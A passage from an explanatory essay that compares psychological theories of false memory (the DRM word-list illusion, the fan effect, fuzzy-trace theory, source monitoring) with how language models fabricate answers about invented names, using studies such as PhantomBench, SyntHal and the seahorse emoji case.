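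Cao and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about GPT-4.1, but they overstate its resemblance to people when they call its errors highly consistent with the human effect. People accept lures about as often as real words, whereas GPT-4.1 accepted every real word and only about one lure in nine. The test contained so few lures that this amounts to roughly one error per test. Cao and colleagues also tested two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and neither accepted any lures. In de Langis and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Llama 3 8B, accepted 6.8%. Differences in wording could account for some of the disagreement, since Cao and colleagues ran each open model only once per condition, while de Langis and colleagues averaged over 30 sets of instructions.

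Neither result helps much in understanding invented conferences, because the models could still read the lists while they answered, which also explains GPT-4.1's perfect score on studied words. A closer test would be to train a model on many documents containing the words of each list but not the lure, and then ask it what the documents contained. Even then, the lure would be an ordinary word that the model already knew from elsewhere.

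### Familiar parts in new combinations

A second experiment by Cao and colleagues is more relevant to the problem of invented names. It uses the fan effect, which psychologists discovered by teaching people facts of the form "The lawyer is in the park". An item's fan is the number of facts it appears in. If participants also learn that the lawyer is in the church, the lawyer has a fan of two. People take longer to recognise a fact and make more mistakes as the fans of its items increase.

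The researchers made up identifiers for objects and locations to keep the model from relying on what it already knew. They paired them so that each identifier appeared in 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12 or 20 facts. GPT-4.1 read 980 such pairs and then judged 1,960 test pairs. Half were real, and half combined an object and a location that had both appeared in the list but never together. The researchers repeated the procedure five times with new identifiers.

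As the fan rose from 1 to 20, the share of recombined pairs that GPT-4.1 accepted rose from 16.9% to 52.5%. It still recognized nearly all real pairs, 97.0% at the lowest fan and 98.8% at the highest, but it became worse at rejecting new combinations of things it had seen many times.

Human results show the same trend over a smaller range. In a 1983 experiment by Reder and Ross, people accepted 9% of related false facts at a fan of 1 and 22% at a fan of 4, with no consistent drop in their recognition of real facts. In an earlier experiment by Wickelgren and Corbett, recognition of real pairs also fell.

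Psychologists often explain the fan effect with an equation from ACT-R, a theory of memory and thought that its developers have turned into a computer model:

A_i = B_i + Σ_j W_j S_ji, where S_ji = S − ln(fan_j)

A_i is the activation of a stored fact, and the higher it is, the easier the fact is to retrieve. B_i is the fact's basic level of activation, which depends on how often and how recently the person has used it. Each cue *j* in the question, such as the lawyer or the park, adds activation in proportion to the attention it receives, W_j, and the strength of its association with the fact, S_ji. This strength has a maximum of S and falls as the cue's fan grows, because the cue's limited activation is divided among more facts. The reduction is the natural logarithm of the fan, which is 0 for a fan of 1 and about 3.0 for a fan of 20.

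The equation therefore predicts that evidence for real pairs should weaken as the fan increases. Cao and colleagues did not fit the equation to their data, but they did measure the evidence by comparing the probabilities that GPT-4.1 assigned to the two possible replies:

a(q) = log [P(old | q) / P(new | q)]

A positive score favours "old" and a negative one favours "new". As the fan increased, the average score for real pairs rose from 6.6 to 8.3. For recombined pairs, it rose from −4.7 (odds of about 110 to 1 against "old") to roughly zero.

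Global matching models predict this pattern better. In one of them, psychologist Douglas Hintzman's MINERVA 2, a test item's familiarity is the sum of its cubed similarities to every stored item, so close matches count for much more than partial ones. Suppose two pairs that share one part have a similarity of ½. At a fan of 1, a recombined pair half-matches two stored pairs, so its familiarity is 2 × (½)³ = 0.25. A real pair matches itself exactly and scores 1. At a fan of 20, the recombined pair half-matches 40 stored pairs and scores 5, while the real pair scores 5.75. With a threshold of 0.6, the model would accept only the real pair at a fan of 1 but both pairs at a fan of 20.

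The length of the test also contributed to the errors. GPT-4.1 answered all the questions in one continuous conversation, and it accepted 12.7% of recombined pairs near the beginning but 64.9% near the end. The researchers mixed the fan levels at random, so question order cannot explain the effect of fan. But identifiers with a high fan also appeared in more test questions, which became part of the text the model was reading, so some of their extra familiarity may have come from the test rather than the original list.

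These recombined pairs resemble "Delta Air train crash" much more closely than the word "sleep" does. A DRM lure such as "sleep" is a real word missing from a list, so the other words can activate an idea the person already has. Nobody has an existing idea of the Delta Air train crash, but a model does have associations with "Delta Air" and with "train crash", and it wrongly treats the combination as something that happened. Global matching can explain this error without an existing idea, just as it can explain why people falsely recognise made-up words and abstract images that resemble ones they have studied.

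The comparison also implies that if familiar parts make an invented name seem real, models should fabricate more about names whose parts occur in many different real names. PhantomBench would be a good test of this because its program joined phrases that recur across real titles with rarer ones. In the closest existing result, Jung and Gonen found a weak link between fabrication and an invented name's resemblance to its originals, but resemblance does not measure how many real names share a part.

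### Associations in the model's weights

The fan experiment still tested the model on text in its context. To find out whether association causes errors in parametric memory, researchers have to study facts a model learned in training.

Yuji Zhang and colleagues found in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) that a common association can suppress a rarer one even when the training text contains no mistakes. Asked to name a famous singer in North Korea, for example, a model answered "Kim Jong Un". The association between the country and its leader was so strong that the word "singer" had too little influence on the answer.

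To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained models on a larger set of *m* statements and a smaller set of *n* statements. The two sets shared most of their wording but had different endings. They gave the model the beginning of a statement from the smaller set and counted how often it produced the ending from the larger set. The rate of this error rose linearly with the logarithm of *m*/*n*, so going from 5 to 10 common statements for each rare one added about as many errors as going from 50 to 100. The error rate also rose with the logarithm of the length of the shared wording relative to the part that differed, and with the logarithm of the model's size.

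This effect of size is the opposite of the one in the word-list results, where larger models rejected more lures. Both can be true, because a larger model may be better at checking a list it can read and also more strongly influenced by common patterns when it must rely on its weights. Fabrication rates in PhantomBench show no steady trend with size, so they don't resolve the question.

In the North Korean question, the common association hides correct answers. A question about an invented train crash has no correct location that an association could hide, so overshadowing does not apply to it directly. But the common link between "where" questions and place names can still suppress the reply that no such event is on record, if the unfamiliar combination in the question has too little influence.

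Another 2025 paper, *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* by Sun and colleagues, offers a way to find which words in a question lead a model to a false answer. It breaks the question into subsequences, which are sets of words in their original order but not necessarily next to each other. Each subsequence makes some continuations more likely and others less so, and the model gives a false answer when the subsequences that favour it outweigh those that favour the true one. To find the subsequences responsible, Sun and colleagues repeatedly replaced random parts of the input and recorded which of the remaining subsequences kept producing the false answer. These subsequences agreed with patterns in the model's training text.

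This method would suit invented names such as the Delta Air train crash. Mistral 7B's reply about a Delta shuttle train at an airport seems to combine associations of an airline with those of a train. Gemma 3 12B's answer, North Tarrytown, has no obvious connection with an airline, so it may have come mostly from "train crash". To test that guess, one could replace "Delta Air" with other phrases and check whether the model still answers North Tarrytown.

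The same associations that can supply a false location can also help a model identify a name as a made-up combination of two real things. The replies that Jung and Gonen count as abstentions include those stating that a name "seems to be a combination of" two known things.

Association therefore explains what a model invents better than it explains whether the model will invent anything. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B have presumably learned many of the same links between airlines, trains and towns, yet Gemma fabricated about eight times as often on PhantomBench. In terms of activation-monitoring theory, the models probably differ more in the second step, monitoring, which has to stop the associated answer from becoming the reply.

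### The seahorse emoji

Outside any experiment, people and language models have both recalled a nonexistent seahorse emoji. Many people are certain that their phones once had one, and they describe it as small, with a curled tail, and usually facing left. But Unicode, the international standard that determines which emoji phones can display, has never included one. Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026) calls this a Mandela effect, a false memory that many people share. The name comes from people's false memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s.

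The claim that the emoji never existed now needs a qualification. Matt Sephton's *Long time no sea* (July 2026) reported a small seahorse among the built-in pictures of a Toshiba word processor from 1988. It stood in for the dragon in a row of zodiac animals, because the Japanese word for seahorse literally means "the dragon's lost child". The discovery can hardly explain the widespread memory, since few of the people who have it are likely to have used that machine, and they remember a picture on a phone. It does show how hard it can be to prove that something never existed.

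Models made the mistake just as confidently. In 2025 the programmer Theia Vogel asked four of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether there was a seahorse emoji. Each model was asked 100 times, and every answer was yes. When users asked chatbots to display the emoji, some printed a fish or a horse, apologised, tried again and kept going for many lines.

In the post on vgel.me, Vogel investigated this with the logit lens, which converts a model's internal activity at an intermediate stage into the words it would produce if it stopped there. Partway through its calculation, Llama 3.3 70B had combined the ideas of "seahorse" and "emoji", just as it would combine "fish" and "emoji" before printing a fish. At the last stage, a model can only output tokens from a fixed set. None matched this combination, so the model printed one that partly matched, such as a tropical fish or a horse.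 That emoji then became part of the model's input, so the model could detect the error.

This explains why the models produced the wrong emoji, but not why they said a seahorse emoji existed. Vogel, quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, suggested two possibilities. The models may have learned the mistake from people who wrote about remembering the emoji. Or people and models may have made the same mistake independently, because many other sea creatures have an emoji, which makes it seem that a seahorse must have one too.

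The second explanation treats the emoji keyboard as a kind of DRM list, with the fish, dolphin, octopus, crab and whale as the listed words and the seahorse as the critical lure. Unlike the laboratory tests on models, this one involves parametric memory, because the models learned about emoji during training and had no list to consult. However, nobody controlled what the models' training text contained. If it included people insisting that they remembered a seahorse emoji, the models may have repeated a common error without inferring anything from the fish and dolphin. De Boer and colleagues would not count that as confabulation.

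Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* dates the online discussion of this false memory to October 2024, and the first known post about ChatGPT's confusion to 8 October of that year. A model answering questions that day had learned its facts earlier, so it cannot have picked up the error from the discussion that followed. But people may have mentioned the emoji in passing for years before the topic became popular. A few casual remarks that assumed it existed might have been enough for the model to learn the error, especially if nobody had yet written a correction.

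For most of PhantomBench's names, models are much less likely to have learned the error from people, because the names do not appear in the documents that Jung and Gonen searched. Models can therefore invent things without a human error to copy, which makes association a plausible explanation for the seahorse but does not confirm it.

Newer models have done better on the seahorse emoji. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, an online exercise in which several models discuss a question, five models agreed that the emoji does not exist. They included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which noted that jellyfish and coral have emoji but the seahorse does not. This is weak evidence about memory, because the models gave their final answers after a discussion in which another model cited Emojipedia. Newer models could also have learned the right answer from the many explanations of the mistake that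 were online by then.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing models on missing emoji that people have not written about. They would list things that have no emoji in Unicode, ask people how strongly the existing emoji bring each one to mind, and search a model's training text for any claim that such an emoji exists. If models still accepted the most strongly associated items when nobody had written about them, association would be enough to produce the error. If they accepted only the seahorse and other well-known cases, human text would be the more likely source.

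## Remembering the gist without the detail: fuzzy-trace theory

Activation-monitoring theory attributes the false memory of "sleep" to links between individual words, while the fuzzy-trace theory of psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna attributes it to the meaning the words share. A person who hears "bed", "rest" and "tired" notices that the list is about sleeping, and later accepts "sleep" as one of the words because it fits. A language model might make a comparable error if it had learned what sort of answer a question calls for but not the answer itself.

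### Two records of the same event

According to the theory, people store two separate records of an experience at the same time. The verbatim trace contains surface details, such as the exact word, its spelling and its colour on the page. The gist trace contains the word's meaning and its relation to other words. Liu and Brainerd (2026), in *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model*, give the example of someone who has read "pine", "oak" and "willow" and must decide whether "maple" was also there. Remembering having read the names of some trees is a reason to accept "maple", while remembering the three exact words is a reason to reject it. Both traces favour accepting "oak". They conflict only over new items that are related to the old ones.

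People also lose access to verbatim traces sooner than to gist traces. After a few days, someone may remember that the list named trees but not which ones.

In recollection rejection, a person rejects a related item because it brings the real one to mind. Brainerd, Reyna and colleagues (2003), in *Recollection rejection*, use the example of a person who studied "couch" and is tested on "sofa". If "sofa" reminds the person of having read "couch", they can confidently reject it. Phantom recollection is the opposite, an error in which the gist is so strong that the person seems to relive seeing "sofa", although it never appeared.

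Vivid memories of the studied words do not always protect people from false ones. Brainerd, Gomes and Moran, in *The Two Recollections* (2014), point out that people recollect words more vividly if they see them several times, study a shorter list, have longer to look at each word, or give the list their full attention. The first two changes reduce false memories, but the other two increase them. The researchers explain this by proposing that people can recollect either the word itself or the circumstances around it, such as a thought it prompted. If the list included "couch" but not "sofa", only remembering the word "couch" itself helps people reject "sofa". They can mistakenly connect the surrounding details with "sofa", which makes the false memory more convincing.

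### An equation for accepting a related item

Brainerd, Reyna and Mojardin (1999), in *Conjoint Recognition*, proposed a test and a mathematical model for measuring these processes. In its simplest form, the probability that a person accepts a related lure such as "sofa" is

P = (1 − R)[S + (1 − S)b]

The terms describe a series of chances to accept or reject the word, as Stahl and Klauer (2008), in *A Simplified Conjoint Recognition Paradigm*, explain:

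- R is the probability of recollection rejection, in which "sofa" retrieves the verbatim trace of "couch" and the person rejects it.
- S is the probability that, when this fails, "sofa" retrieves the gist of "couch" and the person accepts it as familiar.
- b is the probability that a person who retrieves neither trace accepts the word anyway, as a guess.

If R is 0.3, S is 0.5 and b is 0.1, the person accepts "sofa" with probability 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.385. The full model also has a term for phantom recollection, which raises this probability further.

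Researchers can't observe R or S directly, so they give different groups different instructions. One group accepts only studied words, another accepts only new words related to them, and a third accepts both. Someone who remembers "couch" will reject "sofa" under the first instruction and accept it under the second. Researchers assume that someone who remembers only the gist will accept it under either. If people in the first two groups guess equally often, the difference between the groups' acceptance rates for "sofa" is R. With the numbers above, these groups would accept "sofa" 38.5% and 68.5% of the time, which gives R = 0.3. The rate at which people accept unrelated words gives b, and researchers can then solve for S.

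The equation also shows how a false memory can become more common while true memory declines. For a studied word, recollection leads to acceptance, so a matching formula is I + (1 − I)[S + (1 − S)b], where I is the probability of remembering the word itself. In this invented example, verbatim memory fades quickly, gist fades slowly and b stays at 0.1:

| | Soon after study | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
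| Recollection rejection (R) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Recollection of the studied word (I) | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gist (S) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Accepts the lure | 38.5% | 45.5% |
| Accepts the studied word | 82.0% | 60.4% |

There is good evidence that the equation's verbatim and gist estimates measure different things. In experiments that Liu and Brainerd summarise, Stahl and Klauer found that repeating words raised the verbatim estimate for those words but left the gist estimates unchanged. Adding more words from the same category to the list raised the gist estimates. Across 478 sets of results from the original test, the main verbatim estimates also varied with one another but separately from the gist estimates. Still, Stahl and Klauer regard such models as measuring tools rather than complete theories of memory. The equation treats every process as all or nothing, whereas *Towards a unified theory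 of false memory for similar episodes* (2026) proposes a model with similar processes that allows for degrees of confidence.

### Memories that last, and errors that increase with age

If gist outlasts verbatim detail, false memories should last longer than true ones under some conditions. In three experiments with 5- and 8-year-olds, *Are Children's False Memories More Persistent than their True Memories?* (1995) found results that fit this prediction. *The Deese/Roediger–McDermott (DRM) illusion in short-term memory* (2026) found that the length of the delay had opposite effects on true and false recognition, which would be hard to explain if both depended on the same trace. However, Coane and colleagues cite a study by Colbert and McBride as an exception to the usual finding that false memories persist longer.

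More surprisingly, the theory predicts that older children will make more errors than younger ones on lists like the "sleep" list, even though memory improves through childhood. They do, and psychologists call this pattern a developmental reversal. Brainerd, Forrest and colleagues (2006), in *Development of the False-Memory Illusion*, investigated it in children aged 6 to 14. In another experiment, described in the 2021 review *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm*, 11-year-olds had more false memories than 6-year-olds, both immediately and two to three days later. According to the theory, young children remember the separate words but often fail to connect their meanings, so they form a weaker gist.

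This is stronger evidence against the idea that false memories come from poor memory than against activation-monitoring theory. The 2021 review attributes the prediction to children's less extensive semantic networks, and an activation theorist could explain it in much the same way. If a 6-year-old has fewer links between "bed", "drowsy" and "sleep", the list will activate "sleep" less.

### Where the two theories disagree

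Strongly associated words usually have related meanings, so most lists cannot distinguish between the two theories. Coane and colleagues made lists that could distinguish between them. For the missing word "dog", one list contained associated animals, such as "cat" and "wolf", and another contained associated things that share few features with a dog, such as "bone" and "bark". The lists had the same average backward associative strength, so activation-monitoring theory predicts the same number of errors on both. People made more errors on the animal lists, as fuzzy-trace theory predicts, because the animals share more meaning with the missing word. However, the difference also appeared when people studied only six words and answered immediately, even though verbatim memory should have protected them from these errors.

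False memories of words with two meanings are better explained by association than by gist. The word "fall" is linked to "stumble" and "trip" but also to "autumn" and "leaves". A list that mixes these words has no single gist, yet people falsely remembered "fall" about as often as the missing word from a list with one meaning. Indirect links also support association. After studying words such as "faucet", "yacht" and "pool", people sometimes falsely recognised "river", which is linked to them only through "water", "boat" and "swim". Few people could guess the missing word when asked to, so it is hard to see what gist they could have extracted.

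In *How gist and association affect false memory*, Chang, Brainerd and colleagues (2025) compared the theories across the 55 standard lists. They asked 150 students to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly the words of each list were related in meaning, and tested another 530 students on recognition. Taken separately, gist ratings and backward associative strength predicted false recognition about equally well, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.53. When the researchers included both in one analysis, along with other properties of the lists, only gist significantly predicted false recognition. They also analysed false recall, using results from earlier studies, and found that only association significantly predicted it.

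If the same division held for language models, gist would matter more when a user supplies an invented name, and association would matter more when the model produces one, as with fake court cases and software packages. Nobody appears to have tested this. The human result is itself statistical, because the two measures overlap.

### Gist and detail in a language model

The clearest counterpart of a verbatim trace is a passage that a model can recite exactly. Researchers test for this by giving the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with the same words. Models are much more likely to do so when the passage appears many times in the training data, as common software licences do. A model that writes a convincing but new licence is relying on something closer to gist.

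This line is harder to draw for single facts. A model can learn that the Eiffel Tower is in France without memorising any sentence that states it. A more useful distinction is between information about one thing and a pattern that many things share. The Eiffel Tower's location is then the detail, and the gist is that landmarks stand in countries. A model may learn little detail about a rarely mentioned landmark, but it can still use the pattern it learned from the others. This would help explain why the models that Jung and Gonen tested responded to rare real names much as they did to invented ones.

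The comparison is loose because, according to fuzzy-trace theory, people store verbatim and gist traces separately. A language model learns exact passages and general patterns by adjusting the same weights, and it need not keep them apart. Its weights also stay fixed between training runs, so it cannot lose detail just because time passes, as a person does. The closest test of similar forgetting would be to train the model further on other text and see whether it lost exact wording before general content.

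### SyntHal: general rules and invented subjects

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, tested whether models fabricate more when a general rule can supply an answer. Their benchmark, SyntHal, covers 15 relations, such as those between a landmark and its country or a company and its chief executive. For each relation, they invented 200 subjects and asked one question about each, for a total of 3,000. Every question presupposed that its subject existed, as in "What country is Tedoso Hall in?"

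The researchers put the questions to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and told them to answer in one short phrase. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each reply as a refusal or a hallucination, and its labels matched human ones on all 200 replies they checked. The labelling instructions counted any specific answer as a hallucination, even "I am not sure, but his name might be John". PhantomBench would count that reply as an abstention, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.

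To measure how far a relation follows a general rule, the researchers used real facts. While a model processes text, it represents each piece as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. Lu and colleagues took the vector **s** for a subject, such as a real landmark, from the middle of the model's calculation and the vector **o** for the correct answer from near the end. They then looked for one affine map that would turn every subject of a relation into its answer:

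**ô** = W**s** + **c**

W is a table of numbers that multiplies the subject's vector, **c** is a constant vector, and **ô** is the predicted answer. W and **c** are the same for every landmark. The researchers fitted them to three-quarters of the real examples by minimizing the squared differences between **ô** and **o**, with a penalty for large numbers in W. They needed the penalty because the vectors had more entries than there were examples.

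They tested the map on the remaining quarter:

linearity = average of [cos(**ô**, **o**) − cos(**s**, **o**)]

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If a landmark's own vector had a cosine of 0.02 with its country's, and the map's prediction had a cosine of 0.96, that example would score the difference, 0.94. A high average means that one rule works for most subjects. The researchers report scores of 0.94 for a landmark's country and 0.92 for a star's constellation, but only 0.62 for a company's chief executive.

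In all four models, relations with higher linearity had higher fabrication rates on the invented subjects. The table gives the correlation across the 15 relations, and each model's average fabrication rate under three sets of instructions:

| Model | Correlation with linearity | "Answer with a single short phrase" | No added instruction | Answer only if you know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.66 | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0% |
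| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.60 | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0% |

The correlations are for the short-phrase instruction. Squaring them shows that linearity accounts for about a third to 70% of the variation between relations. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in two larger Mistral models, with correlations of 0.90 at 24 billion parameters and 0.58 at 123 billion.

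### How a model might place Tedoso Hall

When asked which country Tedoso Hall is in, one model answered "United States". Lu and colleagues hypothesize that the model has learned something like the affine map from real landmarks. The map can be applied to any input, real or not, so it produces a result for "Tedoso Hall" just as it does for the Eiffel Tower. That result lies among the vectors for countries, and the model prints a country whose vector is close to it.

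The fitting method may explain why the answer is such a common country. A map fitted this way always turns the average subject vector into the average answer vector. If the model has no information about Tedoso Hall except that it sounds like a building, its vector may resemble that of an average landmark, and the prediction will fall near the average of the country vectors in the examples.

A rule of this kind resembles gist because it keeps what many facts have in common and can operate without any particular one. In fuzzy-trace theory, gist supports both true and false memories, and linearity has a similar double effect. When Lu and colleagues asked about real subjects, the models answered correctly more often for the more linear relations. Their wrong answers were also more often of the right type, such as the wrong country rather than something that is not a country, with correlations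 of 0.75 to 0.82.

Gist and association can both contribute to one answer. A model replied "Nike" when asked which company developed the iISO flash shoe, a fitting that attaches a flash to a camera. The question required a company, and the word "shoe" presumably determined which one.

A weak general rule makes fabrication less common but does not prevent it. When asked for the chief executive of Dalete Systems, an invented company, a model answered "Golan Vekstein", who also appears to be invented.

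### Why the correlation does not show a cause

Lu and colleagues say they have no direct evidence that the map causes the fabrications. They fitted it to real landmarks and never applied it to Tedoso Hall to see whether it predicted "United States". To show causation, they would have to alter the relevant activity inside the model and check whether its answers changed.

The most serious alternative explanation is the number of possible answers. There are few continents but many possible fathers, so a question about a continent may be easier both to fit with one rule and to guess. The researchers controlled for this in six ways, and linearity still made a significant difference in five. The difference was not significant (p = 0.09) when they controlled for the effective number of answers, which gives little weight to rare answers. With only 15 relations, a single one can also change the results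 considerably. Leaving out the question about superheroes' enemies raises Gemma's correlation from 0.66 to 0.80.

Some of the names may also have been familiar to the model. Lu and colleagues searched Wikipedia and Wikidata and found possible matches for only five of the 3,000 names, all of them superheroes. But one invented person is called Emily Brown, and a model has probably read about several real people with that name. It should still refuse to name her father, because it can't tell which Emily Brown is meant.

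A training experiment modelled on Stahl and Klauer's could provide better evidence. Researchers could teach one copy of a model about a few made-up landmarks, repeating each fact many times, and teach another copy about many different landmarks, mentioning each only once. If gist causes fabrication, the second copy should be more likely to give a location for a landmark that neither has seen.

### A false memory without a studied list

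A person who falsely remembers "sleep" did study a list of words about sleeping, whereas a language model may have no trace of Tedoso Hall. In the conjoint-recognition model, people accept an unrelated new word only by guessing, with probability b. If Tedoso Hall is unrelated to anything in the training text, the answer "United States" would be a guess under this equation.

One reply is that the model has studied a list, made up of all the halls and other landmarks in its training text. This answers part of the objection, because those examples could have taught the model that halls stand in countries. But people know this too, and someone who has never heard of Tedoso Hall can use such general knowledge to guess that it is in the United States without the hall seeming familiar.

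Qwen's fabrication rate fell from 87.1% to zero when the researchers told it to answer only if it knew, which makes this problem worse. A person can reject "sofa" by remembering "couch", but there is no real hall that Qwen could recall in order to reject Tedoso Hall. Recollection rejection is therefore impossible, R is zero, and the equation becomes P = S + (1 − S)b. An instruction to answer only when sure can reduce b, but in the equation anyone who retrieves the gist accepts the item, so P cannot fall below S. For P to be zero, S would have to be zero, and all of Qwen's earlier inventions would count as guesses. Warnings have a much weaker effect on people's errors with DRM lists.

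This argument has a weakness, because Lu and colleagues report the effect of that instruction only for invented subjects. With the instruction, Qwen might also have refused to say where real landmarks are. Even so, a short instruction removed nearly all the fabrications in three of the four models, which suggests that gist influenced their answers more than it led them to classify the subjects as real.

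Fuzzy-trace theory may suit PhantomBench's names better, since many of them closely resemble real ones. When models declined to answer, they sometimes suggested another name that the user might have meant, much as a person rejects "sofa" by remembering "couch". The theory predicts that a model will do this more often when it knows the real name well. Jung and Gonen did not report how well each model knew the original names, but researchers could test the prediction by asking a model about those names first, then comparing its answers about invented names whose originals it did and did not know.

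## Source monitoring: telling a memory from something made up

According to activation-monitoring theory, a person who thinks of "sleep" after hearing the list can still avoid a false memory by realising that the word came from their own mind. Psychologists call such judgements source monitoring. Reality monitoring is the special case of distinguishing something perceived from something imagined. A language model would need a similar ability to notice that it had just made up a founding date for "Methods in Intelligent Human" rather than learned it in training.

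### How people infer where a memory came from

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) described how people judge where a memory came from, and psychologists still use its framework. Memories carry no label of origin, so people infer the origin from what a memory is like. An encyclopedia article also called *Source Monitoring* gives everyday examples, such as deciding whether one took medication or only thought about taking it.

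According to *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring*, the main cues to a memory's source are its perceptual detail, its time and place, its meaning, the feelings that went with it, and traces of mental effort, which psychologists call cognitive operations. Memories of real events usually have more perceptual detail and fewer traces of effort than memories of imagined events. For example, someone who remembers the taste of a pill probably took it, while someone who mainly remembers deciding whether to take it before or after lunch may only have planned to.

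People often judge whether a memory is real quickly and without noticing, so a vivid memory seems real. They can also reason more slowly from other things they know. Someone who clearly remembers a conversation might realise that they have never met the other speaker and conclude that they imagined it. Both methods can fail, because a dream can be as vivid as a real event and an invented memory can fit everything else the person knows.

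Identifying the source of a memory also takes more complete information than recognising the item, as Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024) explain in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*. A person can therefore be sure they have seen a name before without knowing where.

### Names that become famous overnight

In *Becoming Famous Overnight*, Jacoby, Brown and colleagues (1989) used this gap to make people believe that unknown names were famous. Students read aloud 40 names of unknown people, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, half of them once and half four times. They then judged whether each of 120 names was famous: the 40 they had read, 20 new names of unknown people, and 60 names of mildly famous people, such as Roger Bannister.

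Before the test, the researchers reminded the students that nobody on the first list was famous. Anyone who remembered reading a name there could therefore reject it with certainty. One group of 12 students took the test immediately, and another group of 12 took it 24 hours later. The table shows how often they judged each kind of name to be famous:

| Time of test | Famous names | New unknown names | Unknown names read once | Unknown names read four times |
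|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 64% | 21% | 12% | 3% |
| After 24 hours | 55% | 8% | 16% | 8% |

Students tested on the first day found it easier to reject an unknown name if they had already read it. Students tested the next day were twice as likely to call an unknown name famous if they had read it once. The name still seemed familiar, but they had forgotten why. They made this error even though they were more cautious than the first-day students, who called more of both the famous names and the new unknown names famous.

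In *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989) found further evidence, though from small groups, that a name can seem familiar even when people don't remember where they saw it. Half of their 64 students read the names while listening to a stream of digits for runs of three odd numbers. These distracted students later recognised 43% of the names, compared with 65% for the others. But both groups judged 25% of the unknown names they had read to be famous, compared with 13% or 14% of new ones.

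In a second experiment, Jacoby and colleagues showed that people sometimes fail to use a memory they have. They gave 32 students a longer list and tested them immediately. Students who judged only fame accepted as famous 38% of the unknown names they had read and 32% of new ones. The others also had to say, after each fame judgement, whether the name had been on the list. Their figures were 20% and 23%, so having read a name no longer made them more likely to call it famous. The researchers conclude that recollecting a source is a separate act, which people do not always perform without a prompt.

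Something similar may explain why GPT-OSS 20B rejected most of PhantomBench's names when asked directly whether they were real, yet gave locations for them. A question about existence may prompt a check that a question about location does not. However, the students could check their memory of the list, and it is not clear what GPT-OSS would check.

False fame itself would be most likely to affect names that appear a few times in a model's training data but about which the model has learned little. PhantomBench cannot show this, because its names never occur in Dolma and only their parts can make them seem familiar. A direct test would train a model on lists of invented names labeled as fictional, vary how often each name appears, and later ask the model about the names without showing it the lists. If the human pattern held, the model would fabricate more about a name that appeared once in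 training than about one that never appeared, and further repetition would reduce the error.

### Moses, Noah and Princess Lolita

The question about Moses and the Ark, which de Boer and colleagues use to compare people with language models, also tests monitoring. Psychologists call the error a semantic illusion, because people accept the wrong name even though they know the right one. *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010) used such questions to study patients who confabulated, patients who did not, and controls. Participants judged whether statements were true, including one that Moses brought two animals of each kind onto the Ark. Because each statement supplied an answer, participants had little need to search their memories and mainly had to check the answer given.

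The researchers varied how closely the wrong name was related to the right one, which changed the strength of the illusion in all three groups. Both patient groups had more trouble than the controls rejecting related names. Only the patients who confabulated also accepted unrelated names unusually often. Accepting a near match is therefore a common failure of checking, while accepting an answer that plainly does not fit seems more specific to confabulation.

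Of the models that de Langis and colleagues tested on word lists, only Qwen2 7B resembled the confabulating patients, because it accepted unrelated words as readily as related ones. The tasks differ too much to show a shared cause, but researchers could easily give models the same Ark statements.

Patients who confabulate know, or once knew, that the Ark was Noah's, but they behave differently when asked about things that never existed. In *Forms of confabulation* (2012), Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues asked 25 patients with amnesia about 15 nonexistent people, places and words, with questions such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a watercove?" Twenty patients invented nothing. The other five gave a total of 15 invented answers, a fabrication rate of 4% for the whole group. A third of those answers came from one man, who also said that soldiers had landed a helicopter in his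 garden to kill him because he was a spy.

The same patients confabulated readily about their own lives. All 19 who took a questionnaire on personal memories, orientation and general knowledge gave at least one false answer, and 18 of them did so on questions about events. Amnesia alone, then, does not make people describe nonexistent things nearly as often as many language models do. It is also uncertain whether source confusion causes confabulation in people. Nahum and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Johnson and two other researchers in which a patient who confabulated did no worse on tests of source memory than patients who did not confabulate.

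### Which cues a model could use

Most of the cues in Johnson and colleagues' framework have no obvious equivalent in a model's weights. Ordinary training changes the weights without recording which document led to each change. If a text says that an encyclopedia reported a certain date, a model may learn that, but as another fact about the world rather than a record of which document it was trained on.

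Detail is also a poor cue, because a model can write as much about an invented conference as about a real one. Traces of effort don't help either, because a model invents and recalls answers by the same process. In Lu and colleagues' account, the same general rule that places the Eiffel Tower in France also places Tedoso Hall in the United States. A model's internal activity may still differ between the two cases, since some models have known-entity features, which become active for names the model has facts about.

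A model can also reason as people do when they judge a memory slowly. It might conclude that a train crash serious enough to have a name would have appeared in many documents, so having no other information about the "Delta Air train crash" is evidence that it didn't happen. This reasoning works better for disasters than for minor conferences, which can be real and still leave almost no written record.

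Chat software marks which text in a conversation came from the user and which came from the model. This gives the model a cue about the text's source that human memory lacks.

### Three meanings of "source"

Suppose that a chatbot states that "Methods in Intelligent Human" began in 1998. A question about the source of that date could mean any of the following:

- Did the user or the chatbot introduce the date into this conversation?
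- Did the model learn the date in training, or did it make the date up?
- If the model learned the date, which document taught it?

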